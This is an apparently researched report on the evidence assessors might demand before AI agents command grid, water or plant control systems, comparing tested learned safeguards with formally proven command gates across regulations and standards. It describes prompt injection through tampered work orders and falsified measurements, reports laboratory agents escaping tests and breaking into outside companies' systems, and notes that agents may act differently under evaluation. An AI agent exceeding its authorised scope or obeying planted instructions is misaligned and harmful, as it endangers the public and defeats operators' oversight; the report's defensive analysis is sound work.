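# Evidence Required Before AI Agents Act on Critical Infrastructure Control Systems

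## Control systems, AI agents and two kinds of safety evidence

A control system is the set of computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that runs a physical process such as a power grid, a waterworks or a refinery. Engineers also call it operational technology (OT), to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) used in offices. For decades, control systems have acted without a person involved at every step. The new proposal is to let AI agents issue some of the commands. An AI agent is software built on a learned model, usually a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through tools. Before a utility lets an agent issue commands, a regulator or assessor may have to decide whether it is safe enough, and on what evidence. One kind of evidence is a measured record of how often a safeguard catches unsafe commands. The other is a mathematical proof that no command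 can cause a particular harm if certain assumptions hold.

### From the control room to the valve

Engineers commonly describe a control system using the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. The table below follows the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

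| Level | Equipment | Established or potential uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, breakers, motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) and remote terminal units (RTUs), small computers that regulate one process or site | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
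| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and the supervisory software behind them | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems and historians, which store past measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Language models and agents for workflow, analysis of exported plant data |

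Suppose an operator at a water utility wants to fill a tank some kilometres from the control centre. The operator reads the tank's level on a screen at Level 2 and enters a new target level, called a set point. A control server sends the set point by radio, cable, telephone line or satellite to an RTU or PLC at the tank. That controller, at Level 1, compares the set point with the sensor's reading, calculates how far the inlet valve should open and signals the valve's actuator at Level 0. The valve moves, the sensor measures the new level, and the loop repeats. Each cycle takes between milliseconds and minutes, according to the 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute. On a grid the path is much the same, with a circuit breaker in place of the valve. When the breaker opens, the power its line carried shifts to other lines at once.

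A controller at one site usually doesn't have data on the whole network. Local limits stop some bad commands, but the controller may still carry out a well-formed command that overloads a line fifty kilometres away.

In an office, staff can usually recover from a software error by restoring a file, reversing a payment or restarting a server. NIST warns that even a restart is often unacceptable in a control system, because many processes run continuously and operators must plan outages days or weeks ahead. A correct command that arrives late may do as much damage as a wrong one, and restoring a backup cannot undo physical damage such as a release of untreated sewage into a river. Errors can also spread. In an example from NIST's guide, the loss of a microwave link leaves operators unable to monitor and control part of a transmission grid. A large generating unit then goes offline, a substation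 loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that stops water treatment and refineries.

A safeguard can also create a hazard by blocking a necessary command, such as an operator's command to shed load in an emergency. Refusing a doubtful request is nearly always the safe choice in an office and often is in a control room, but in a control room someone has to check that refusing is safe.

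### What an agent adds to ordinary automation

A conventional PLC runs logic that an engineer wrote. The same measurements produce the same output, and another engineer can read and test the program. A language-model agent takes in free text (work orders, alarm messages, equipment manuals) as well as measurements, and it composes its own sequence of actions from the tools it has. Developers also usually build some randomness into language models, so the same request can produce different commands. An agent's flexibility is useful because it can connect a maintenance ticket to an alarm in a way no programmer anticipated, but it also means that nobody can list in advance everything the agent might do.

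The speed of language models limits where they fit. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of the research, place the model as a slow supervisor above a fast conventional controller. In simplified form, the control signal at time *t* is

*u*(*t*) = κ(*x*(*t*); θ(*t*ₖ)),

where *x* is the state of the process, κ is the conventional control law and θ is a set of parameters, such as set points or limits, that the language model chose when someone or something last called on it, at time *t*ₖ. The inner loop runs every few milliseconds. The model revises θ every few seconds or minutes, and between calls the last value stays in force. A wrong θ therefore does not make the controller erratic. The controller pursues the wrong goal competently until the next revision, which may be long enough to fill a tank past its rim. Du and Chan find that formal proofs of stability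 for such arrangements are widely lacking, and they name this as the field's central open problem.

The word "agent" has no single agreed meaning. Haufe's *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, a German trade article of September 2026, points out that the German Energy Agency uses it for cooperating software components that follow fixed rules, whereas Germany's federal office for information security uses it for software based on a language model that can act without a person confirming each step. The article's test, whether the system has permission to write or only to read, is more useful to an assessor than either definition. A product sold as an agent is in effect an assistant if it can only read data.

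### Where agents stand in 2026

As of October 2026, no publicly documented case exists of a language-model agent with direct control of a working grid, waterworks or industrial plant. Such trials may have happened without being reported, since companies have little reason to advertise them. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) reports that engineers and operators are experimenting with AI tools on their own, often without clear rules for how the tools may interact with critical systems. Krans and Idzikowski, who work for a company that builds industrial control systems, place most industrial deployments in the earliest phase, in which an agent monitors equipment, flags anomalies and makes recommendations, and a person decides.

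The deployments that companies do describe fit this pattern. The California grid operator uses a group of language-model agents in production to review planned outages. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that they analyse more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, and that human reviewers have the final say. Khuhro, who wrote it, is an executive at the vendor, so the performance figures deserve some caution. Duke Energy, a large US utility, uses agents to prepare studies of new grid connections, which is planning work rather than control. Engineers make all final decisions, according to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*.

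GridCompanion, a control-room agent from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, is closer to live grid control. Fraunhofer's *A Secure Energy Future* describes a pilot with three German grid operators that began in February 2026, in which the agent runs the usual analyses and staff decide what to do. Haufe notes that the agent has read-only access in its pilots, and VDE dialog's *Grid operations* (2026) also says it does not interfere with the running of the grid. By contrast, an office agent at a distribution company, described in the same Haufe article, writes to the network planning data, and staff check the results.

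Learned controllers of another type do hold direct control. The Japanese automation company Yokogawa has developed one by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the best results. Yokogawa (2023) reports that this controller ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for almost a year before the owner formally adopted it, and claims a world first. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that the controller is still in routine use there. At the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Yokogawa (2025) reports that several such controllers, which it calls AI agents, directly run the removal of acid gas. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the engineers trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's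 own safety functions still applied.

These cases show that operators will let a learned model control valves under some conditions, but the evidence from them applies poorly to language models. The Yokogawa controllers have a narrow task and work from process data, so an attacker cannot steer them with a sentence planted in a document, although falsified measurements might mislead them. A year of good performance on one column is also evidence only about ordinary operation, because it did not test the controller against someone trying to cause an accident.

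In simulation, research prototypes that use language models go further than the commercial systems. Schäfer and Kummerow, at Fraunhofer, built an agent that relieves overloaded lines by switching the layout of a simulated distribution grid or adjusting transformers. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five language-model systems for power grids and finds that four execute actions, for tasks such as dispatching generators or clearing limit violations, while the fifth only answers questions and draws displays. None of the published descriptions mentions a fixed, non-learned check of each action's physical consequences before the action is released.

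### Three sources of an unsafe command

An agent may issue an unsafe command because it is mistaken, because somebody has deceived it, or because it has exceeded the scope its operators authorised. The command, such as an instruction to open a particular breaker, can look identical in all three cases, but safety evidence that addresses one cause may be worthless for another.

Mistakes are the most familiar problem. Language models produce plausible falsehoods. Khuhro describes a panel at which a researcher from a US national laboratory said that the models invent categories of grid data and sometimes ignore instructions. The kind of mistake that matters most here is what Rafy calls "action blindness", in which the agent fills in every field of a command correctly but misses what the command will do to the network. For example, it might issue a valid command to open a real breaker without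 recognizing that this will cut off a district.

Deception requires an outside attacker. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order tells the agent to open a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The attacker can do this through a supplier's document or a maintenance ticket, without touching the control system. In a related attack, false data injection, the attacker falsifies measurements so that the operator's picture of the process is wrong but looks consistent, and the agent then reasons soundly from them. Assessors should worry most about persistent adversaries, who can try many times, learn from each failure and adapt to the known defence.

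An AI agent can exceed its scope without a mistake about physics or an outside attacker. Until 2026, many engineers could treat this as hypothetical. That year, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in separate incidents and broke into the working systems of outside companies. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that each laboratory's agents compromised several companies, apparently with ease and without human direction. By all indications, he writes, nobody was using the agents for a targeted attack, and the intrusions were side effects of attempts to reach another goal. The incidents occurred during the laboratories' own testing, not in plant control.

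Simonovich argues that infrastructure operators should nevertheless treat them as near-misses. He seems right, since an agent that dispatches generators also pursues a goal and could stumble on a similar shortcut. The comparison is weaker, though, because a laboratory's test may give an agent tools that a dispatch agent would not ordinarily have. A narrower worry still applies to a plant, which is that an agent that finds an unplanned route to a controller also bypasses any safeguard on the planned one.

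### A measured rate and a proof

A learned safeguard is a trained model that flags or blocks unsafe inputs, plans or commands. Developers can't work out its performance from its design, so they run a collection of unsafe examples through it and count how many it catches. This produces claims such as "it caught 99% of the unsafe commands we tried". That figure describes only the commands tested and may not hold for later ones.

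A formal proof of safety shows mathematically that a system cannot enter a defined unsafe state under stated assumptions. For example, it might prove that no command the system issues can overfill a tank, provided that the level sensor reads correctly, the valve closes when commanded, and no water comes in by another pipe. The guarantee is absolute rather than a percentage, but it applies only while all the assumptions hold.

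It is hard to see how anyone could prove such a thing about a large language model directly. Engineers instead put a gate between the agent and the equipment, a component outside the agent that every command must pass, and prove something about the gate. (A gate can also contain a learned safeguard, in which case its evidence is again a measured rate.) Rafy defines one for a power grid:

*G*(*x*, *a*) = 1 if the command *a* is well formed and *f*(*x*, *a*) lies in *S*; otherwise 0.

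*x* is the current state of the grid, *f* is a model that predicts the state after the command, and *S* is the set of safe states, in which the grid stays connected, no line carries more than its rating, generators stay within their limits, and any cut in supply stays within a set limit. The gate releases a command only when *G* = 1. Otherwise it withholds the command, lists the limits the command would break, and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller. The three-line proof assumes that every command goes through the gate, that the equipment carries out only released commands, and that the model predicts correctly.

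Rafy then compared this gate with a simple text filter, cruder than a learned safeguard, which blocked proposals based on four visible signs of prompt injection. In 500 simulated attacks, a random generator standing in for a compromised agent proposed 421 unsafe commands. The filter let 210 through because the disguised injections carried none of those signs. The gate let none through, but the same grid model was used both to label commands unsafe and to determine which ones the gate released, so this result shows only that the program followed its own rule. When Rafy gave the gate wrong figures for load or line ratings, it began to release unsafe commands.

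A rate measured on realistic work is a reasonable guide to an agent's honest mistakes, because the test produces them in roughly the same proportions as the agent's daily work. It is a poor guide to a persistent adversary, who looks for commands the safeguard misses and keeps using them. The gate's proof covers mistakes and planted instructions equally well, because it does not depend on why the agent proposed a command. The proof does not extend to falsified measurements, which corrupt the state *x* that the gate uses in its calculations. It also assumes that every command goes through the gate, and an agent that exceeds its scope could violate that assumption. Rafy's design addresses this by giving the agent no credentials for the equipment, but whether that prevents the agent from bypassing the gate in a real plant depends on the plant's networks and access rights, which line-flow calculations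 cannot verify.

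## What regulators ask for today

No regulator appears to have set a threshold that AI agents must meet before acting on control systems. Official guidance on such agents is voluntary, and the rules that bind operators mostly predate language models. Those rules apply to an agent only because they cover any computer or person that can affect the equipment. An operator who wants permission for an agent therefore has to build a case from general safety law, sector cybersecurity rules and technical standards. The assessor has to decide how far evidence gathered for those purposes shows that the agent's commands are safe.

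### Nine agencies on AI in control systems

The most direct official text is the set of principles that CISA and eight partner agencies published on 3 December 2025. The agencies state that the principles are voluntary and impose no requirements, so an inspector can't fine a utility for ignoring them. However, a regulator investigating an accident might well ask why the utility ignored them.

The agencies' firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems, because they can fabricate plausible answers. By safety they mean functional safety, the protection of people and property from the physical process. This plainly rules out using a language model to decide whether to shut down an overheating boiler. It is less clear how the statement applies to an agent that picks a new target level for a tank, which is an ordinary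 operating decision until the level is close to the rim. An operator could argue that the agent only proposes the level and that a gate makes the safety decision. This seems a fair reading, but the evidence would then have to show that the gate, rather than the agent, is reliable.

The agencies advise operators to limit what AI controls directly without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. They don't say how strict the limit should be, but they warn that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they want human intervention to be triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the state of the plant.

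The evidence the agencies describe comes mostly from tests done in stages. The operator first tests the AI on infrastructure built for testing, where crude simulations allow quick repetition, and then on realistic systems outside production, with real controller hardware connected. After that, the AI goes into the working plant for further tests. The operator should know in which states the AI fails, how many false alarms and misses to expect, and how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events. The agencies also want a performance threshold below which the plant returns to conventional automation, and logs that record the AI's actions under its own identity.

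They leave the operator to set all the values. Their worked example is an imaginary system that predicts failures in an industrial generator. The system must give 30 days' warning, cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, and keep its data traffic below 80% of the network's capacity. The example requires only that false alarms be "rare" and gives no figure for missed failures. That may be enough for maintenance advice, where the stated risk is that someone replaces a part too early, but an assessor could not use it for an agent that opens breakers.

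The agencies prefer designs in which data flows out of the control network and nothing outside has a persistent connection back in. A monitoring tool can work this way, but an agent that issues commands cannot, because its commands have to travel into the network. An operator who wants such an agent has to justify departing from this design. The agencies also tell operators to find out from vendors what AI their products contain and to keep the ability to switch it off, since some control devices now come with AI built in.

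The agencies write that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office IT, that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that auditors may struggle to trace an AI's decisions. They recommend three documents from the European standards body ETSI, all on the security of AI models and their supply chains. They consider it an open question whether tools that explain a model's decisions are adequate for control systems.

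### Six agencies on agents

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain later wrote guidance specifically on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which NSA (2026) announced on 30 April. It is also advisory, but more restrictive. The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems.

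Opening a breaker on a transmission line is hard to describe as low-risk. But the agencies wrote the document for IT environments, and they refer readers to the December 2025 principles for governance in control systems. A utility that reads both still cannot tell whether an agent may send commands to the process at all. The cautious reading is that it may do so only where a bad command would have minor, reversible effects, or where a person approves each command that could have more serious ones. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to start with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to keep human approval for high-impact actions.

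The agencies say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent. They should classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Reversibility is a good test for control systems because some physical damage is permanent. For high-stakes actions, the agencies suggest human approval in addition to agreement among several agents. Such agreement is weak evidence if the agents run on the same model and have read the same tampered work order.

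They also want the system to check an agent's authority at every request. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an outdated "allow" decision. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool in the workflow of an agent that approves purchases, inherits the agent's privileges and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent performed every step. A deceived agent at a utility could leave the same kind of record, with each command correctly signed and logged.

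The agencies recommend "safety contracts", which are constraints that the agent cannot override and which resemble a gate. They also recommend a learned safeguard, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. They don't say which of the two an assessor should trust more or what evidence either needs.

The agencies recommend red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. They also recommend sampling many answers to the same prompt to show the full range of an agent's behaviour, varying its tools and autonomy, and repeatedly assessing whether it can get past its guardrails, monitors and human approvers. They concede that many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording, differ between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. These gaps, they write, can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They add that agents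 may behave differently during evaluation. An assessor who accepts these limitations can't treat a good test score as sufficient on its own, even though the guidance offers mostly tests.

The more promising recommendation is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding hazards in the interactions between a system's parts. The analyst takes each command in turn and asks how harm could result if the command is missing when needed, given when it shouldn't be, given too early or too late, or applied for too long or too short a time. For the inlet valve of a water tank, the dangerous cases include an "open" command when the tank is nearly full and a "close" command that arrives late. The analyst turns each case into a constraint, such as a level above which the valve must not open. STPA produces the list of unsafe states that a proof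 has to start from, but it does not supply the proof itself.

The agencies also want an agent to stop and refer the matter to a person when it is uncertain. Stopping is not always safe in a control room, so an operator who adopts this rule has to show what the process does while the agent waits for an answer.

### Electricity in North America

The electricity sector has binding rules and inspectors to enforce them. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Congress made these standards enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*.

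NERC's operating standards are written for a grid run by people. Standard PER-003 requires grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with system operators who hold a NERC certificate, and NERC's glossary defines an Operating Instruction as a command by operating personnel. A language model can't hold a certificate, so an agent in a transmission control room would presumably have to act under a certified operator who answers for its commands. Automatic systems have adjusted generators every few seconds for decades, so the standards don't forbid automation, but they don't address how much judgement an operator may hand over to software. NERC published a non-binding white paper on machine learning in real-time operations in 2024.

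Standard TOP-001 requires transmission operators to ensure that someone assesses the condition of the grid at least every 30 minutes. These assessments are a useful independent check, but an agent could issue many commands between them.

Cybersecurity falls under a separate set of standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), which sort computer systems into high, medium and low impact. Broadly, the standards cover a device if its loss or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. A server whose agent can open transmission breakers would almost certainly qualify. The utility would then have to control access to the server, record its configuration, manage its vendors and keep logs, with stricter requirements at the higher impact levels. Auditors check compliance by examining documents and records. These checks don't establish that the agent's commands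 are safe, so a fully compliant server could still host an agent that opens the wrong breaker.

In March 2026, FERC approved eleven revised standards that let utilities run several virtual machines on shared hardware, and a new standard for low-impact systems, CIP-003-11, according to T&D World's *FERC Approves Rules to Strengthen Reliability of American Power Grid*. The new standard requires utilities to better protect remote users' passwords and to detect intrusions. It does not state what share of intrusions a utility must catch, which is typical of CIP standards.

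NERC considers the standards incomplete. In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), staff report that most of the operational technology behind generation, transmission and balancing now lies outside the high and medium tiers. They also find that measurements and control signals often cross public telecommunications networks without encryption, on links that the current rules do not cover. An attacker could falsify measurements on these links, and a gate's formal proof does not cover falsified measurements. NERC's staff want to extend protection to these links and speed up work on rules for cloud services, where many large language models run. The recommendations in the roadmap's summary do not single out AI agents.

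*Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that NERC is considering moving its standards from rules tied to particular hardware towards rules that state an objective and let the utility choose the means. That would make it easier to host an agent, but it would also give the assessor more to judge, because the utility would have to argue that its chosen means achieve the objective.

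FERC's recent orders related to AI mostly concern data centres as electricity customers. In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads by the end of the year, because data centres can change their demand almost instantly and destabilise the grid. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC submitted its proposal in November. These standards do not address what an AI agent may command.

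### Nuclear power

The clearest legal obstacle to an autonomous agent is a long-standing US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for power reactors (10 CFR 50.54). Only a licensed operator or senior operator may manipulate a reactor's controls, apart from trainees under supervision. Other equipment that can affect reactivity or power may be operated only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. Licences go to people who have passed an examination, so an agent could advise a licensed operator, but it is difficult to see how it could work the controls itself. The Commission has been rewriting its rules under a May 2025 executive order that set a November 2026 deadline for final versions, so an assessor needs to check the wording in force at the time of the assessment.

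The Commission's cybersecurity rule (10 CFR 73.54) also applies to digital systems that perform safety functions. It requires licensees to provide high assurance that those systems are protected against cyber attack, but it doesn't give a percentage for "high assurance".

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals, and the site operator must produce a safety case showing how it meets them. For computer-based safety systems, ONR's assessment principles call for two separate lines of evidence. The first shows that the developers built the software to a high standard, with a specification and checks at each stage. The second comes from independent examination and testing of the finished product. An operator would have great trouble producing the first for a large language model, because nobody specified what its billions of parameters should do. The operator could produce both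 for a gate written in conventional code, and a formal proof would count towards them. ONR's approach therefore gives operators the most obvious reason, of all the regimes covered here, to put a simple gate around a complicated agent.

The US, British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper in September 2024, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It creates no requirements. The regulators suggest judging an AI system by its autonomy and the consequences of its failure, and designing the rest of the plant so that an AI failure is tolerable. They set no numerical limits for autonomy or consequences.

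### Water, pipelines and railways

American water utilities face far lighter demands. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including risks to computers and automated controls, prepare an emergency plan, and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done both. The law doesn't require a utility to test a new controller or show the results to anyone. In March 2023, the EPA tried to add cybersecurity to routine state inspections, but it withdrew the plan that October after states and water associations challenged it in court. A small utility could therefore connect an AI agent to its pumps without any required federal review of the evidence.

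Two regulators oversee pipelines. The federal pipeline safety agency requires operators to define each human controller's authority and, after changes that affect safety, to verify that control-room displays match the equipment in the field. Since the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, the Transportation Security Administration has issued security directives that require operators of critical pipelines to separate office networks from control networks, so that the pipeline can keep running if an attacker takes over the office side. An agent that reads office email and also sends commands to valves would create the connection that the directives are meant to prevent.

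Railway signalling has the rule closest to what an assessor of AI agents might want. Before an American railroid introduces a new processor-based signalling or train control product, it must prepare a safety plan with a risk assessment (49 CFR Part 236). The assessment must show, with a high degree of confidence, that the product will not raise risk above the previous level. This relative threshold would be harder to apply to an agent on a power grid, because the risk would depend on attackers who may not have targeted the old system in the same way.

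### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the only major law discussed here that explicitly covers AI in critical infrastructure. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Whether this covers an agent depends on the meaning of "safety component". The Act's definition includes any component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An agent that controls a gas network could easily meet the second condition. But the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, and that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. Under that description, a learned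 safeguard is high-risk, while the agent it monitors may not be. The preamble also excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, which might exempt a filter that only detects prompt injection. A gate that follows rules written entirely by engineers probably isn't an AI system under the Act.

The Act sets the most specific evidence requirements of any of these laws for systems that count as high-risk. The provider must choose metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance to suit the system's purpose, and test the system against them. It must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, make the system resistant to manipulation, and design it so that people can oversee it and intervene. The Act doesn't require a formal proof. For critical infrastructure, the provider also assesses its own conformity, without an outside body. A provider could therefore pick an easy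 set of attacks, set a modest threshold and pass, unless the authorities later object.

These duties do not apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. The new dates, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), are 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Meanwhile, operators remain subject to NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, which requires appropriate and proportionate measures but sets no test for AI.

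### Britain

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and relies heavily on general safety law. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must reduce risks to workers and the public so far as is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has confirmed that this duty covers AI. It expects a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety, and appropriate controls, including against cyber threats. Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances have a further duty under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015. The largest must submit a safety report showing that they have taken all measures necessary to prevent major accidents.

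"Reasonably practicable" means that an employer may stop adding precautions only when the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This could affect the choice between the two kinds of evidence. If a proven gate is available at moderate cost, an operator who relies on a learned filter alone may find it hard to explain why the gate wasn't reasonably practicable. No reported court case appears to have tested that argument on AI.

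In May 2025, the energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in the energy sector. It covers governance, risk management and staff competence, and describes good practice without adding obligations. Ofgem's binding powers over security come from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which it enforces jointly with the government. Like NIS2, the regulations require appropriate and proportionate measures and leave the operator to justify them.

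### The technical standards underneath

Assessors turn to technical standards to interpret phrases such as "appropriate measures". A standard binds an operator only when a law, licence or contract adopts it, but regulators often treat it as the benchmark for good practice, as HSE does with IEC 61508.

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a permitted range for the likelihood of dangerous failure, and recommends software development techniques for each level. Its second edition, from 2010, mentions artificial intelligence only as a technique for correcting faults, and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. That entry covers a narrow use and was written long before language models, so it isn't a general ban on AI, but anyone who departs from it must justify doing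 so. The same edition recommends formal proof for verifying software at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer who leaves it out must give a reason, which is the closest any of these instruments comes to requiring formal proof.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, was written to fill the gap on AI, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. It classifies AI by how well existing safety methods apply to the technology and by the role the AI plays. The most demanding role is carrying out a safety function, and a less demanding one is operating outside that function but being able to affect it, for example by triggering it more often. Under this scheme, a learned safeguard that blocks dangerous commands needs stronger evidence than the agent, provided that something else reliably protects the process from the agent. The report also describes using a supervising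 function to keep an AI system's output within safe limits, which is the idea behind a gate.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor with actual requirements, was still in draft in 2025. Operators who cite it should say which version they followed and whether it was final.

For security, the usual reference is the IEC 62443 series, which divides a plant into zones and controls the connections between them. Its security levels are based on the threat a system should withstand, from accidental misuse at level 1 to attackers with sophisticated methods, extensive resources and specialist knowledge of control systems at level 4. A persistent adversary belongs at level 3 or 4. But the requirements at those levels cover things like authentication, access rights and message integrity. An instruction planted in a genuine work order can pass all of these checks because it arrives by a permitted route from an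 authorised user. Compliance with IEC 62443 is therefore good evidence that an agent cannot bypass the gate, but it provides little evidence that nobody can deceive the agent.

| Instrument | Binding? | Evidence named | Detection threshold or proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency principles, December 2025 | No | Staged tests, expected error rates, logs, red teaming | Neither; operator sets its own thresholds |
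| Six-agency guidance on agents, 2026 | No | Threat models, red teaming, repeated evaluations, STPA | Neither |
| NERC operating standards | Yes | Certified operators, regular assessments of the grid | Neither |
| NERC CIP standards | Yes | Access records, configurations, logs | Neither; intrusion detection without a required rate |
| US reactor rules | Yes | Licensed operators, high assurance of cybersecurity | Neither |
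| ONR licensing and assessment principles | Licence yes; principles guide assessors | Safety case, quality of development, independent checks | Neither specifically for AI; proof can contribute |
| US–UK–Canada nuclear paper, 2024 | No | Consequences of failure, degree of autonomy | Neither |
| US water law | Yes, above 3,300 people served | Certified risk assessment and emergency plan | Neither |
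| US pipeline rules | Yes | Defined roles, verified displays, separated networks | Neither |
| US train control rules | Yes | Safety plan and risk assessment | No detection rate; risk must not exceed its previous level |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure | Tests, declared accuracy, robustness, human oversight | Provider chooses the threshold; no proof |
| British health and safety law | Yes | Risk assessment; safety report at major hazard sites | Neither; risk reduced so far as reasonably practicable |
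| Ofgem AI guidance, 2025 | No | Governance, risk management, staff competence | Neither |
| IEC 61508 | Where a law, licence or contract adopts it | Development records, verification, failure targets | No detection rate for AI; proof recommended from SIL 2 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Analysis of the AI's technology and role | Neither |
| IEC 62443 | Where a law, licence or contract adopts it | Zones, access controls, security levels | Neither |

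## Setting the safety target and dividing it among protection layers

Since no regulator has set a figure for AI agents, the operator has to propose a target and show that the plant meets it. The target has to be precise, because no evidence can settle a question as vague as "Is the agent safe?" Oil, gas and chemical plants can set such a target using IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to the process industries. Engineers name the harm, decide how often they could tolerate it, and work out whether the barriers against it are good enough. Most of this method also works for an AI agent, but it fails when somebody is trying to cause the harm, and the assessor then needs a second kind of target.

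### From a list of commands to a claim

An agent at a water treatment works might be allowed to adjust pumps, tank levels and the dosing of caustic soda, which makes acidic water less corrosive to pipes. The operator starts by listing every command the equipment will accept from the agent's account, which an engineer can do even though the agent's decisions are unpredictable. The list should include commands the agent does not need for its job. If the agent only has to keep a tank full but its account can also write to the dosing controller, dosing belongs on the list.

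For each command, engineers identify the worst credible result, meaning the worst that could physically happen if no later barrier worked. IEC requires them to consider start-up, shutdown, maintenance and upsets as well as normal operation. A usually harmless command may be dangerous during maintenance, when technicians have switched off a protective device. Engineers should also analyze what could happen if a command is missing.

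| Command | Worst credible result | Severity | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise a tank's target level | The tank overflows and floods a road | Moderate | Mostly, within days |
| Stop a supply pump | Pressure drops and dirty water seeps into the pipes | Serious | Partly, after days of flushing |
| Raise the caustic soda dose | Customers drink or wash in water that burns | Severe | No |
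| Fix the dosing rate, then cut the flow | Customers drink or wash in water that burns | Severe | No |
| No command to cut the intake when the river turns muddy | Poorly treated water reaches customers | Severe | No |

A command should count as reversible only if someone would notice the problem and intervene before it harmed anyone. Changing the setting back may come too late. An operator can correct a caustic soda dose in seconds, but can't recall the water that has already reached people's taps.

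Dangerous sequences of commands are harder to find than dangerous single commands. Suppose the dosing pump adds 2 grams of caustic soda per second to a flow of 100 litres per second, giving 20 milligrams per litre. The agent fixes the pump at that rate so that a technician can service the flow meter. Later, it cuts the flow to 5 litres per second while staff wash a filter. Together, the two commands raise the dose to 400 milligrams per litre, which is strong enough to injure skin and eyes. A safeguard that checks each command by itself could pass both, because each is routine.

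IEC requires a similar check from engineers who specify a safety instrumented system, the separate automatic system that brings a process to a safe state. They must define any process states that are safe individually but hazardous in combination, such as several vessels releasing gas to the same flare at once. An agent with 40 possible commands can issue 2.56 million different sequences of four, too many to review one at a time. It is more practical for engineers to start from the harmful state, here strongly alkaline water at the outlet, and work out which combinations of flow, dose and pump mode produce it. The STPA method that the six agencies recommend helps with this.

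The operator can then write a claim, which for the water works might read, "Commands from the agent, alone or in sequence, will not cause water above pH 11 to leave the works more than once in 100,000 years." This claim is useful because someone could show it to be false. The figure means a chance of 1 in 100,000 each year and doesn't predict that the works will last that long.

IEC does not set the tolerable frequency. The 2003 edition notes that the necessary risk reduction varies with the application and national law, and it lets engineers use graphical methods in place of numbers. Some regulators publish reference points. Britain's HSE has long treated a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the highest an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Suppose the utility decides that all the agent's commands together may cause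 a serious injury no more than once in 10,000 years, and the analysis has found ten ways to cause one. An even split allows each of them to cause one no more than once in 100,000 years. Giving every hazard the full allowance would allow ten times the target.

### What the integrity levels measure

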